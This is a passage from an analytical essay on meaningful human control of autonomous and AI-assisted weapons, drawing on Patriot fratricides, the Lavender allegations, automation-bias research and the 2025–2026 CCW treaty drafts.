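León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher at the Asser Institute, would rely less heavily on individuals. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), he describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. The drone was flying without any link to its operators when it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. He writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

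Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law deals badly with unintended deaths caused by autonomous weapons. International criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, so prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The CCW expert group's latest report covers human control before and during deployment, but once jamming cuts the link to the weapon, only what people did before launch can count as human control. The report also assigns no responsibility to the companies that build these systems. He therefore wants enforceable obligations for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the manufacturers.

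The Zaporizhzhia case is an imperfect example of a responsibility gap. Somebody chose to attack a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object unless it serves the enemy's forces. A court could judge that choice without working out who controlled the drone in its last seconds. His proposal is more useful for cases like the one in the valley, where the target type was lawful and everybody took care.

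Additional Protocol I already makes a warring party responsible for all acts of its armed forces and, where the case demands it, liable to pay compensation for violations. This avoids the problem of many hands, since a claimant need not find out which officer was at fault. But compensation still requires a violation, and the meteorologist's death may not involve one. To cover such a death, states would have to accept strict liability, under which they pay for a wrongful strike even if everyone acted with reasonable care. Castellanos-Jankiewicz does not specify whether liability should be strict, although this could determine whether victims are compensated.

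*Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026) notes that companies make the design choices that shape military AI long before anyone deploys it, which is a clear reason to hold them liable. But the legal obstacles are considerable. The US Supreme Court's 1988 decision in *Boyle v. United Technologies* protects military suppliers from many claims over defective designs if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. The engineers in the valley case would probably qualify for this protection. *Contemporary accomplices?* (ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2026) examines whether providers of AI targeting systems could be guilty of war crimes under the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court. That court can try only individuals, so an executive might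 face charges but the company could not.

A manufacturer also controls only some of the risk. It can improve the weapon's target recognition or limit its flight time, but the commander chooses where to use it. If the company pays for every mistake, the armed force has less reason to choose that place carefully, while if the state pays for everything, the company has less reason to fix recognition errors. It would be better to share the cost according to who could have reduced the risk, but that requires the detailed inquiry into each party's role that strict liability was supposed to avoid.

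### Whether liability restores control

Paying compensation after a strike cannot give anyone control over that strike. An insurer, for example, pays for car crashes without controlling the cars. The Asser Institute similarly describes Castellanos-Jankiewicz's proposal as a way to close the enforcement gap when human control is absent.

Liability can still improve control over later strikes, because people who expect to pay have a reason to be careful. Suppose a state owes $1 million for each civilian whom a munition kills by mistake. In the careful version of the valley case, the expected cost is $100 per mission, which hardly matters if the munition costs $50,000. In the careless version it is $4,000, which might be enough to make somebody ask about the false-match rate. A search that made three fatal mistakes per mission would cost $3 million each time, which few states would ignore. Liability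 would therefore discourage the most reckless uses but have little effect on small risks, even when a force repeats them thousands of times. These figures also assume that victims can prove what happened and that a court will hear them, which is optimistic in wartime.

Even where the incentive works, it acts on design, planning and the choice of weapon. A state might respond by keeping a person in contact with the munition throughout its flight, which would restore control over individual strikes, or it might find it cheaper to improve the software and pay for the remaining deaths. A defender of the sufficiency claim could accept the cheaper response, but a critic who wants a person to judge each attack could not, however large the payments. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March 2026 that meaningful responsibility is possible only with meaningful human control. That may be too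 strong, given Himmelreich's argument that people can answer for risks whose results they do not control. But it is plainly a mistake to infer that somebody is in control because somebody is liable.

Individual liability can encourage the arrangement Elish warns about. An armed force that fears prosecutions could assign one operator to watch twenty munitions, with an abort button for each. After a bad strike, investigators would find a trained person who had the authority to stop it and did not. Stricter penalties for that person would make the post more useful to everyone above it.

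## Whether the person who approves an attack still decides anything

Since about 1980, crews have supervised automated air-defence weapons and been able to abort an attack. Bode and Watts (2021) examined this experience in *Meaning-less Human Control* and concluded that operators often keep the formal decision about a target but lack the time, information or understanding to make it. They also argued that armed forces have come to accept this as normal, and that practice has therefore lowered the standard of human control while diplomats are still debating what it should be.

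### Twenty-eight air-defence systems

Bode and Watts catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated, from guns that protect ships to weapons that intercept ballistic missiles. They traced each system's upgrades and, where they could find figures, recorded two rough indicators of how much an operator can do. One is how long a system in automatic mode takes to engage a target after detecting it. The other is how many targets it can handle at once. Five of the short-range systems, including the Goalkeeper gun, reportedly respond in about six seconds. Russia's S-400 reportedly takes nine or ten seconds and can engage up to 36 targets at once.

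At such speeds, approving an attack (level 3 of Sharkey's scale) can become no different from being able to veto one (level 4). Bode and Watts point out that an operator who nominally approves each shot may have only a few seconds to object.

The catalogue relies on manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets, think-tank reports and the press, so Bode and Watts call its entries indicative. Manufacturers may exaggerate, rules of engagement are mostly secret, and a crew may rarely use its system's automatic mode. A six-second response is also not alarming in itself if a gun fires only at missiles over open sea.

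Bode and Watts studied what operators did in five cases where air defences shot down airliners or friendly aircraft. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* destroyed an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board, four minutes after it appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending. The captain also didn't know that Aegis had automatically changed the airliner's track number and given the old number to a navy plane landing on a carrier. The frigate *Sides*, which had no Aegis, received the same radar data. Its captain held fire because the airliner wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft.

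The *Vincennes* crew trusted their system too little, while crews in other cases trusted theirs too much. Bode and Watts attribute both errors to the complexity of working with such machines. The changed track number makes this plausible for the *Vincennes*, but an explanation that covers both too much trust and too little would fit almost any accident. The sample contains only failures, so it is useful evidence of how approval goes wrong but can't show how often operators catch a machine's mistake.

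The claim about a lowered standard is harder to prove because Bode and Watts infer it from what states do. Their best evidence is an American law that since 1987 has forbidden ballistic missile defences to use lethal force "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". Nobody has ever defined an affirmative human decision, and an Army psychologist whom they quote says that in practice the requirement can mean little more than "having a warm body at the system's control station". Similarly, the British government told the House of Lords in 2014 that a human authorises every weapon release, even by the Phalanx ship gun. But Phalanx can find and fire at targets by itself in automatic mode, so authorising a release may mean no more than switching that mode on.

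Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged in 2020 that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to stay within meaningful human control, because they work within tight limits and a person can override them. Bode and Watts think this is too generous. These systems do set a precedent for weak supervision, but a narrower one than the report's title suggests, because people who tolerate it for a gun that shoots at missiles have not necessarily accepted it for a munition that seeks out vehicles.

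### How Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft

The best-documented cases in the sample come from the American Patriot system, which killed three allied airmen during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. John Hawley, the psychologist whom Bode and Watts quote, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) traces the trouble to the system's origins. Patriot needs an operator's authorisation to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system built to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where many friendly aircraft fly.

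Hawley's early studies supported the view that the software was too "brittle", or unreliable in ambiguous situations, to be left in automatic mode against aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use that mode. But in 1991 crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles because the missiles left too little time for a person to manage each step. The Army was pleased with its performance, and Hawley urged caution in 1992 without success.

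In 2003 Patriot had the job of stopping ballistic missiles. It had no assigned role against aircraft, but crews could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) sets out how this led to the first shootdown, in the early hours of 23 March local time:

1. A British Tornado returning from Iraq began to descend towards its base in Kuwait. Its identification equipment, which should answer coded radio queries with a signal that it is friendly, had a fault that its crew didn't know about.
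2. A Patriot battery's computer matched the descent to its profile of an anti-radiation missile. The screen showed such a missile coming straight at the battery.
3. The Patriot crew queried the object and received no reply. They could use only the encrypted query, because they had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft used.
4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their headquarters only by radio through another battery.
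5. They fired, as their rules of engagement allowed, and killed both men in the Tornado.

A person made this decision, with more time to think than many air-defence operators get. The British inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

After this, commanders added a second check. Batteries could stay in automatic mode, but with their launchers on standby, unable to fire until someone returned them to "ready". On 2 April, electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile on the radar, and the officer in charge of tactics at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer wanted only to prepare for an engagement and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in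 automatic mode. The first available launcher fired, and Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

US Central Command's investigation concluded that operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to a 2004 Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database. This is compatible with Hawley's account, since they could all have believed the jet was a missile without the officer intending to fire yet. But only Hawley's account explains how a safeguard designed to require a human decision caused the weapon to fire when the officer thought that decision had yet to be made.

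| Kind of cause | Tornado | F/A-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | A missile profile so broad that a descending aircraft fitted it; an identification fault that the cockpit may not have displayed | A false radar track; a "ready" setting that released automatic fire |
| Training | Practice with generic threats and too little with false alarms | Poor preparation for supervising automatic mode |
| Doctrine and organisation | Instructions to fire early; loose rules of engagement; missing codes and communications; flight routes that ignored the batteries' positions | A standby rule added while batteries stayed in automatic mode |
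| Operator | Firing within the minute instead of waiting | An order whose effect the officer did not foresee; no abort after launch |

The categories overlap, because the crew that fired early did what its training and doctrine required. An Army board still recommended a reprimand for the tactical officer because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley thought the recommendation was unwarranted and called it hindsight. The recommendation looks much like an example of Elish's moral crumple zone.

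The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles during the campaign and judged eight to be successes and the ninth a probable success. The two shootdowns of coalition aircraft bring Patriot's total to 11 engagements, so 18% of them hit friendly aircraft. Yet coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or one shootdown for every 20,500. A crew could hardly learn to distrust a system that made so few mistakes, since most of what it engaged really was a missile and the rare exception looked the same on the screen.

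Defenders of the institutional account can draw considerable support from this case. A better missile profile, the right codes or a different flight route might have saved the Tornado, and its crew would probably have survived if their identification equipment had worked. The operators at the console controlled none of these in the minute they had. Removing the operators would not have helped, because the computer had already classified the aircraft as a missile and, in automatic mode, would have fired unless somebody intervened.

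The same history is evidence against the claim that institutions correct their faults. The Defense Science Board noted that the identification system had performed poorly in many training exercises and was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. After one successful war, the Army had also dropped its advice against automatic mode, then reduced its crews' training and experience because it trusted the software.

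The proposed remedies were sensible. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, records that the Army Research Laboratory wanted more expert crews and automation redesigned around effective operator control. The Defense Science Board asked for new software, displays and training to give operators more control. The changes that followed were weaker. Bode and Watts report that crews received somewhat longer training of much the same kind, and that the Army did not run its experimental training as planned. New rules required crews to get permission from an Air Force authority before engaging. Hawley says that this took Patriot out of the fight, because a ballistic missile arrives too soon for crews to ask permission.

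### Twenty seconds for each name

Officers in Gaza chose when to strike, so they weren't under the time pressure that an attacker's speed put on Patriot crews. In *Lavender*, an investigation for the magazine +972, Abraham (2024) relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe a program of the same name that picked out suspected militants. The program scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how many characteristics they shared with militants. At one point its list held as many as 37,000 names, according to Fortune (2024), although intelligence officers knew that the program was right only about 90% of the time.

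Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt these lists, without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence or thoroughly check why the software had chosen somebody. An extract in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a source who called the human a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male.

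The Israeli military disputes this account. It confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said the output is only advisory and humans still make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). Nover notes in *Israel's lethal AI* that the military did not deny that Lavender existed. Fortune could not verify the sources' claims, so the 20-second and 90% figures are serious allegations rather than established facts. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a human may have approved every strike, as the military says, while knowing almost nothing about the person on the screen.

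If the figures are right, one officer could have checked the whole list in 206 hours, or about five working weeks. If the 10% error rate held across the list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong. The true figure could be higher, because the data behind Lavender reportedly included some civil defence workers, and its accuracy depends on whom the army counted as a militant.

A longer look would not necessarily have helped. Suppose a list of 100 names contains ten mistakes, two of them women. Checking the target's sex removes those two and leaves the other eight, whether the officer spends 20 seconds or 20 minutes on the check. To catch the rest, the officer would need evidence that did not come from the software, such as the raw intelligence that the policy let officers skip. The reviewers who failed to notice that a target in Belgrade was the Chinese embassy had a similar problem.

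Lavender is a decision-support system, so a treaty confined to autonomous weapons would not cover it. Critics of distributed control still see it as a clear example of an institution that continued to say humans decide after its own policy had taken most of the decision away from them. A defender can reply that the policy was at fault and that the army could have ordered a proper review. Both the criticism and the reply are right, but the reply implies that an institution can take decisions away from people as easily as it can support them in making them.

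### What experiments show about trust in machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) report the largest experiment on it in a security setting in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. In this preregistered study, they gave an identification task to a representative sample of 9,000 adults in nine countries with AI industries of different sizes. They tested how people's responses changed with the difficulty of the task, whether a decision aid was a human or an AI, and whether the aid was described as highly competent or less so.

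As Horowitz and Kahn expected, background knowledge of AI mattered, but its effect was not linear. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to using it. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little and levelled off among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding of it. The difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI and how competent the aid was said to be also made a difference.

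The experiment doesn't establish that a short familiarisation course is the worst amount of training an army could give, though it may be. The participants already had their knowledge of AI before the experiment, and people who have studied AI probably differ from others in other ways too. The participants were also ordinary adults in no danger, and a trained crew under missile attack may be more careful or much less.

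Horowitz (2026), writing about nuclear stability, expects automation bias to become less likely as people gain knowledge and experience of AI. His experiment gives some reason to think this is true of individuals. The Army's experience with Patriot points the other way, and an institution's familiarity with a system evidently does not replace an operator's. Success in 1991 made the Army more trusting of Patriot, and the Army then gave individual operators less of the experience that might have made them sceptical.

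Kahn and colleagues warn that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users into obvious errors. They draw on accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defences, and recommend changes to training, design and organisational processes. These changes have to be in place before an operator sits down at the console, which again fits the institutional account.

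### Whether supervisors can judge independently

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, is less hopeful about such repairs. In *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Schwarz (2018) starts from the social power of digital technology and asks whether people are well equipped to keep control of weapons that rely on AI. Schwarz argues that these systems shape the judgement of the people who supervise them, so a better screen and more time are not enough to make that judgement independent. Schwarz doubts that meaningful human control, as the debate has framed it, is enough to secure moral responsibility for the use of force.

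In both Patriot and Lavender, the software classifies the potential target, which is the hardest part of the decision, before the human starts. A Patriot crew that sees the symbol for an incoming missile starts by asking whether to defend itself, not what the object is. Rather than first asking whether the man is a combatant, an officer who receives a name with a high score from Lavender looks for a reason to reject it, and may have been told that even this is unnecessary.

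A machine's influence on its operators has limits. The captain of the *Sides* resisted the interpretation that the *Vincennes* had settled on, which would be a counterexample if Schwarz meant that nobody can judge a machine's output independently. The *Vincennes* crew misread a display that was correct, and the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade shows that the problem is not confined to AI. A more defensible claim is that independence has to be demonstrated for a particular crew and system, and that a person's presence at the console does not demonstrate it.

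That claim is also a problem for people who would move control to an earlier stage. If a system can shape an operator's judgement, it can also shape the judgement of the commanders and reviewers who act earlier. Commanders who decide where to send a munition may use software to estimate how many civilians are there, and reviewers may rely on a manufacturer's simulations, although both usually have more time than an operator and can look for a second source.

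### Repairing the approval or removing it

Some writers draw the opposite lesson from such failures and question the value of the human in the loop. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that a system sometimes works better without a person in the loop. Its examples include ships' self-defence systems and groups of hundreds of drones that share information and change their behaviour faster than anyone can follow. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* holds that people's over-reliance on machines is a greater danger than autonomy itself.

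The evidence from 2003 does not support abolishing the approval altogether, although a state could use these arguments to do so. The Patriot crew failed to correct a mistake that the computer had made. Their failure is a reason to doubt that approval works as a safeguard, but it does not show that the machine is reliable.

Bode and Watts want to make the operator's approval a real decision. They think operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to fail, and know enough about the surroundings. Operators must also be able to question the system's output, partly by consulting other sources, and to abort the attack. Bode and Watts conclude that control at the point of use is the decisive part of human control. Their own cases support a weaker conclusion. Operators need this knowledge and these abilities, but only engineers, trainers and commanders can supply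 them, so control at the point of use depends on the earlier stages as much as it corrects them.

Some weapons must act too quickly for an operator, however well trained, to deliberate for long. For example, a gun may have to engage a missile within six seconds. Any human control then lies in the limits that people set beforehand, and a state would do better to defend those limits openly than to claim that the operator decided. That false claim can also lead reviewers to relax the limits, as in the careless version of the valley case.

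Human control also depends on what a weapon does when no approval arrives. In January 2020 an Iranian air-defence crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner for a cruise missile. Iranian officials said that the operator had sought authorisation but could not get through, because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. Iran's rules required approval from someone higher up, but the operator fired without it, and 176 people died.

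The problem is growing as weapons search for longer and further from their users. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* observes that armed forces usually operate loitering munitions with human approval, though some appear able to apply force without it. The ICRC also cites the development of swarms as a reason for concern about human control. In the Zaporizhzhia strike, the Russian drone carried on without a link to its operators. The operator's approval remains necessary only if a munition breaks off its attack when the link fails. If it continues, the attack can go ahead without approval whenever the enemy can jam the radio. Engineers decide which it will do long before any operator is involved.

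## Whether outsiders can check control, and what the treaty drafts show

Outsiders can't tell by looking at a munition whether it will break off its attack or carry on when the radio link fails. That depends on its software, which a state can change between flights. Most of what the institutional account counts as control is just as hard to see. States keep their test results, legal opinions, rules of engagement and launch orders to themselves, so outsiders checking a claim of control have to rely on what the state chooses to release.

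### What outsiders can learn from a weapon review

The weapon review is the only one of these records that a treaty requires. But Article 36 of Additional Protocol I does not oblige a state to publish its review, show it to another government or even announce that one took place. The article also binds only states that have joined the Protocol. The United States has not ratified it, although the Pentagon's own rules require legal reviews. Turkey is not a party either. On 2 September 2026, its delegates asked the CCW's expert group not to copy the Protocol's wording into a text meant for everyone, according to an automatic transcript of the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

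In the December 2025 rolling text, the GGE on LAWS encouraged states to exchange "relevant practices" on reviews, but only voluntarily and with allowance for national security and commercial secrets. The United Arab Emirates called these restrictions very important. Other governments might learn from such an exchange how a ministry organises its reviews, but they would not learn what its lawyers concluded about a particular munition.

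Software makes the problem worse because a review can go out of date. The December draft said states should review any modification with a significant impact on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. New Zealand pointed out in September that states may need a review to find out whether a modification has such an impact. Suppose a manufacturer retrains the radar-hunting munition's recognition software and reports no significant change. If officials accept this, no lawyer looks at the new version, and outsiders don't learn that officials had to decide whether it needed a review.

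It may also be unclear what the reviewers should examine. The expert group's final report described such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology "operating together". Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. Sari argues on EJIL: Talk! that the old wording would have excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, because the battery can fire without it. The new wording might include sensors and analytical software just because they could contribute to a strike, and these might then need their own weapon review. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the two versions mean the same thing. If Sari is right, even an outsider who obtained a review might be unable to tell whether it covered the combination of components used in a particular strike.

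Secrecy makes it hard to check both institutional control and a rule that a person must approve every strike, though critics sometimes write as if it affected only institutional control. Nobody can tell from a bomb crater whether an Israeli officer spent 20 seconds or 20 minutes on a name that Lavender had supplied. But an investigator checking that approval could start with one decision about one strike. To check a claim of institutional control, the investigator would need the test reports, the legal review, the training records and the launch order, as well as some idea of whether each office had simply relied on the others.

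The expert group never came close to agreeing on outside inspection. Its drafts called for states to have *internal* mechanisms for investigating incidents, and some states resisted even this. Russia called the paragraph an attempt to interfere in states' internal affairs and wanted it removed. The United States wanted "should" instead of "must" because it considered such mechanisms good practice, not a legal obligation. Pakistan replied that the paragraph let each state choose its own procedure.

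At most, outsiders could have hoped for a duty to keep records that somebody might later demand. The June 2026 draft contained the beginnings of such a duty, called "traceability". *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean news magazine Hankyoreh 21 (한겨레21), reports that a University of Nottingham representative told the group this meant recording, preserving and reconstructing a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour.

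### From the 2019 principles to the 2026 report

Critics suspect that governments talk about a weapon's whole life cycle to avoid committing to control its attacks. If they are right, references to the life cycle should have replaced limits on engagements in later treaty drafts.

The 2019 Guiding Principles fit this suspicion best. They allow human-machine interaction to take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life cycle, as long as the weapon's use complies with the law. None of the eleven principles requires a person to decide on an attack, or limits how long a weapon may search or how many targets it may strike. Moyes had reason to worry that the principles' chain of command could remain intact without anyone being responsible in a useful sense.

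By December 2025 the text was much more specific. States were to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements that a weapon could undertake by itself. They were also to ensure that it could not significantly change its mission parameters, including through machine learning during the mission, without human intervention. A human was to assess the legal obligations, in particular the effects of identifying, selecting and engaging targets. The draft also prohibited the use of a weapon whose effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires. It kept the earlier call for human judgement and control across the life cycle.

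No government had accepted these limits as obligations, so their later removal did not break an agreement. Most of them were worded with "should", and the group prefaced the draft with a warning that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus".

The chair's June 2026 text kept most of these clauses and restored a requirement missing from the December draft, that a weapon be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. By July, the text had lost the December draft's restriction of use to military objects, which the ICRC understood as objects that are military by nature. In its August working paper, the ICRC asked the group to restore this restriction and add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. It still considered the July draft a strong enough basis for treaty negotiations, and urged states to keep the detail in the measures on human judgement and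 control. It also called the testing and reliability requirements essential to making human control meaningful, and so treated work early in the life cycle as part of controlling an attack rather than an alternative to it.

The expert group met for the last time from 31 August to 4 September. The table compares the main clauses. It is based on 한겨레21's comparison of the June text with the adopted report, and on the chair's summary of the outcome.

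| Subject | 2019 principles | December 2025 | June 2026 | Report of 4 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | Human–machine interaction at various stages of the life cycle | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Number of engagements | No limit | States should limit it | States should limit it | Limit removed |
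| Changes to target or mission parameters | No rule | No significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | No substantial change to either without human execution or approval | Rule removed |
| Effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | No specific ban | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | Ban removed; use and anticipated effects must be capable of being understood |
| Predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability | Not mentioned | Not required in these terms | Required | All four terms removed |
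| Making or transferring weapons that cannot be used lawfully | No ban | States to refrain, with exceptions for training and countermeasures | States to refrain | Removed |
| Review of modified weapons | Review of new weapons only | States should review significant changes | Review required | Specific clause removed |

In August, before the session, the chair had suggested replacing the limit on the number of engagements with wording about the "scale of operations", and one observer organisation asked for the numerical limit to be restored. A limit on scale is vaguer, because an attack in which one munition strikes forty vehicles in a valley might count as a small operation or a very large one, depending on who describes it.

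The final report kept more than readers might infer from the table. Human Rights Watch, in *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), welcomed the characterisation of these weapons, the restrictions on systems that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and the requirement for human involvement. The chair said the group had also specified how states exercise control and human judgement, and had kept measures on accountability.

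But Human Rights Watch also found that the group had removed the references to design and development, which fits poorly with the critics' account of the diplomacy. The American delegation, which wanted to remove the ban on unanticipated effects, also objected to the phrase "across the life cycle" in the paragraphs on legal reviews and testing. The United States and Russia both asked the chair to delete the paragraph under which states should take the agreed elements into account in design, development and use. American delegates made a dilution argument too, saying that telling states to take the elements "into account" would dilute the elements that are legal obligations.

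The states that defended the early-stage duties were largely the ones that wanted tighter control over attacks. Pakistan, for instance, told the group that the paragraphs on reviews, testing and accountability showed how a state makes itself capable of exercising human judgement and control. The clauses on design and the clauses on engagements also had many opponents in common, and the final report was weaker on both, so neither set replaced the other in the drafts.

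A government can also follow a rule at home that it refuses to accept as an international obligation. The Pentagon's directive requires a substantially changed weapon to go through senior review again, but American delegates told the group that an obligation to review weapons applies to *new* ones. They proposed instead that states should also review changes that might make a weapon unlawful in all circumstances, or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use was lawful. Brazil thought this might solve the problem of deciding which changes are significant. The group adopted neither version.

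Human Rights Watch also objected that the report narrows the text from all international law to humanitarian law. The chair's phrase, "international law applicable in armed conflict", may be slightly wider than humanitarian law, but the narrowing still leaves out policing, where human rights law permits force only as a last resort. The ICRC had warned in August that weapons built to target people could end up being used in policing.

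### The reasons that states gave

American delegates said the ban on weapons whose effects cannot be anticipated and limited was unclear and duplicated another paragraph requiring lawful use in general. They could accept the ideas of anticipating and limiting effects but not a new prohibition. Israel's delegation wanted to keep "limited" and drop "anticipated". It argued that the law requires a reasonable effort to assess the expected harm from the information available before an attack, but does not require foresight of a weapon's effects for its use to be lawful.

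These objections are hard to reconcile, because a clause that duplicates existing law adds no duty, but Israel thought this one would. The wording of Additional Protocol I gives Israel some support, because it classifies an attack as indiscriminate if it uses means whose effects cannot be *limited* as the Protocol requires. But proportionality depends on *expected* harm, and an attacker who has no idea what a weapon will do cannot form a reasonable expectation. Austria therefore had a good case when it replied that the clause fully reflected existing law and that no delegation had challenged it during its long time in the draft. Austria's reply implies that removing the clause took away no existing protection.

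Duplication is normal in this convention. The ICRC reminded delegates that the CCW's amended protocol on mines first restates general rules that apply to all weapons and then adds specific restrictions on mines. Ireland said, "IHL is a floor, not a ceiling." The Philippines described a disagreement between two groups, one that considered existing humanitarian law sufficient and another that wanted further safeguards for autonomous weapons.

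Some of the American objections were correct, so they weren't necessarily attempts to weaken human control. An earlier draft stated that humanitarian law applies "regardless of the technology used". The United States pointed out that some humanitarian rules apply only to particular technologies, such as mines and incendiary weapons, and the chair removed the phrase.

The argument over undefined terms concerned predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. Russia said it did not know what these concepts meant or how anyone would apply them, but offered to work on definitions. India would accept "predictable" and "reliable" if the group rephrased the requirement, but not "traceable" and "explainable", which it said were not terms of humanitarian law and had no common interpretation.

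Pakistan gave the fullest reply, arguing that a commander can judge a weapon's effects in advance only if its behaviour is predictable, and can depend on that judgement only if the weapon is reliable, meaning that it behaves consistently. After an attack, nobody can investigate or assign responsibility without traceability and explainability. 한겨레21 illustrates why these properties matter with the example of a weapon trained to recognise fighters who carry rifles. The weapon may have learned to recognise anyone carrying a long thin object, and so attack somebody with an umbrella or a crutch. Ordinary testing might never reveal this error if nobody thought to include such objects.

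On 3 September the University of Nottingham's representative offered definitions of three of the terms, including traceability, and said that people in robotics and AI already used them. This weakens the claim that nobody knew what the terms meant, though a definition that works for engineers may still leave a government unsure what would count as a breach, and delegates had only a day left to decide.

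Turkey objected, "Absolute predictability is not a realistic technical standard for learning systems." Pakistan answered that it was not asking for absolute predictability. The draft had earlier required weapons to be *adequately* predictable, but the chair had removed the qualifier because some delegates found it ambiguous. Turkey and France both asked for it back. Restoring it would have met Turkey's objection, though someone would have had to decide what counted as adequate. Israel complained that unexpected things happen constantly in battle, but the disputed ban referred to what humanitarian law requires in the circumstances and did not demand perfect foresight.

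Turkey raised a different difficulty with the paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons. It argued that humanitarian law regulates use, and that states ban manufacture only through particular treaties, such as those on chemical weapons or cluster munitions. The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September. According to the United Nations transcript of that morning, he explained that some states could not accept "shall", while "should" might weaken existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted this. The deletion mattered particularly for the design-stage account, because the paragraph contained the direct instruction to states not to build a weapon that nobody could use lawfully.

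### "Human judgement and control" or "control and human judgement"

American delegates rejected the term "human control" in March. By September the dispute was about word order, and 한겨레21 describes it as among the most contentious of the session. The June text required "human judgement and control", where "human" naturally applies to both nouns. Changing the order to "control and human judgement" makes it apply only to judgement.

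Portugal and Pakistan, which had defined the two terms separately in 2025, were among those who wanted to keep the June order. Their side feared that in the reversed phrase, control could mean something a machine does without human involvement. The words can reasonably be read that way. Suppose software keeps the radar-hunting munition inside a boundary and shuts it down after two hours, but nobody can call it back. An engineer would say the munition is under control. If a commander also exercised judgement before launch, the state could claim both control and human judgement.

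The group adopted the reversed order. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that a week later, at a preparatory meeting for the Review Conference, the chair described the result as a requirement for control and human judgement. Human Rights Watch, however, summarised the report as affirming "human control and judgment", so supporters of the old wording may continue to read "human" as applying to both control and judgement.

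The June phrase would also have left much open. A state could still have said that the commander who set the boundary and the time limit was the human in control. Neither phrase specifies when a person must act or whether that person must be able to stop a strike. The supporting measures did more to settle those points, and a treaty with the reversed phrase and firm limits on engagements would constrain states more than one with the June phrase and no limits.

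At the preparatory meeting, Russia said human control was important for complying with humanitarian law but wanted each state to decide on the forms and methods. That is a more direct route to weak control than any reference to the life cycle, because a government that defines control for itself can locate it in design, in doctrine or in an operator's abort button, and can change the definition when a new weapon arrives.

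### The Review Conference of November 2026

The expert group could only recommend next steps. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states that supported negotiating binding rules by the end of the September session. These included 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, or about 55%. Support grew during the Review Conference, which began on 16 November. At its midpoint, 98 states backed a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*.

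Under the consensus rule, these numbers could not decide the outcome. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, followed the wording through the final days:

1. A majority supported a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028.
2. By Thursday evening delegates had put its main parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
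3. On Friday afternoon a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law.
4. During the night this became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
5. At about two in the morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
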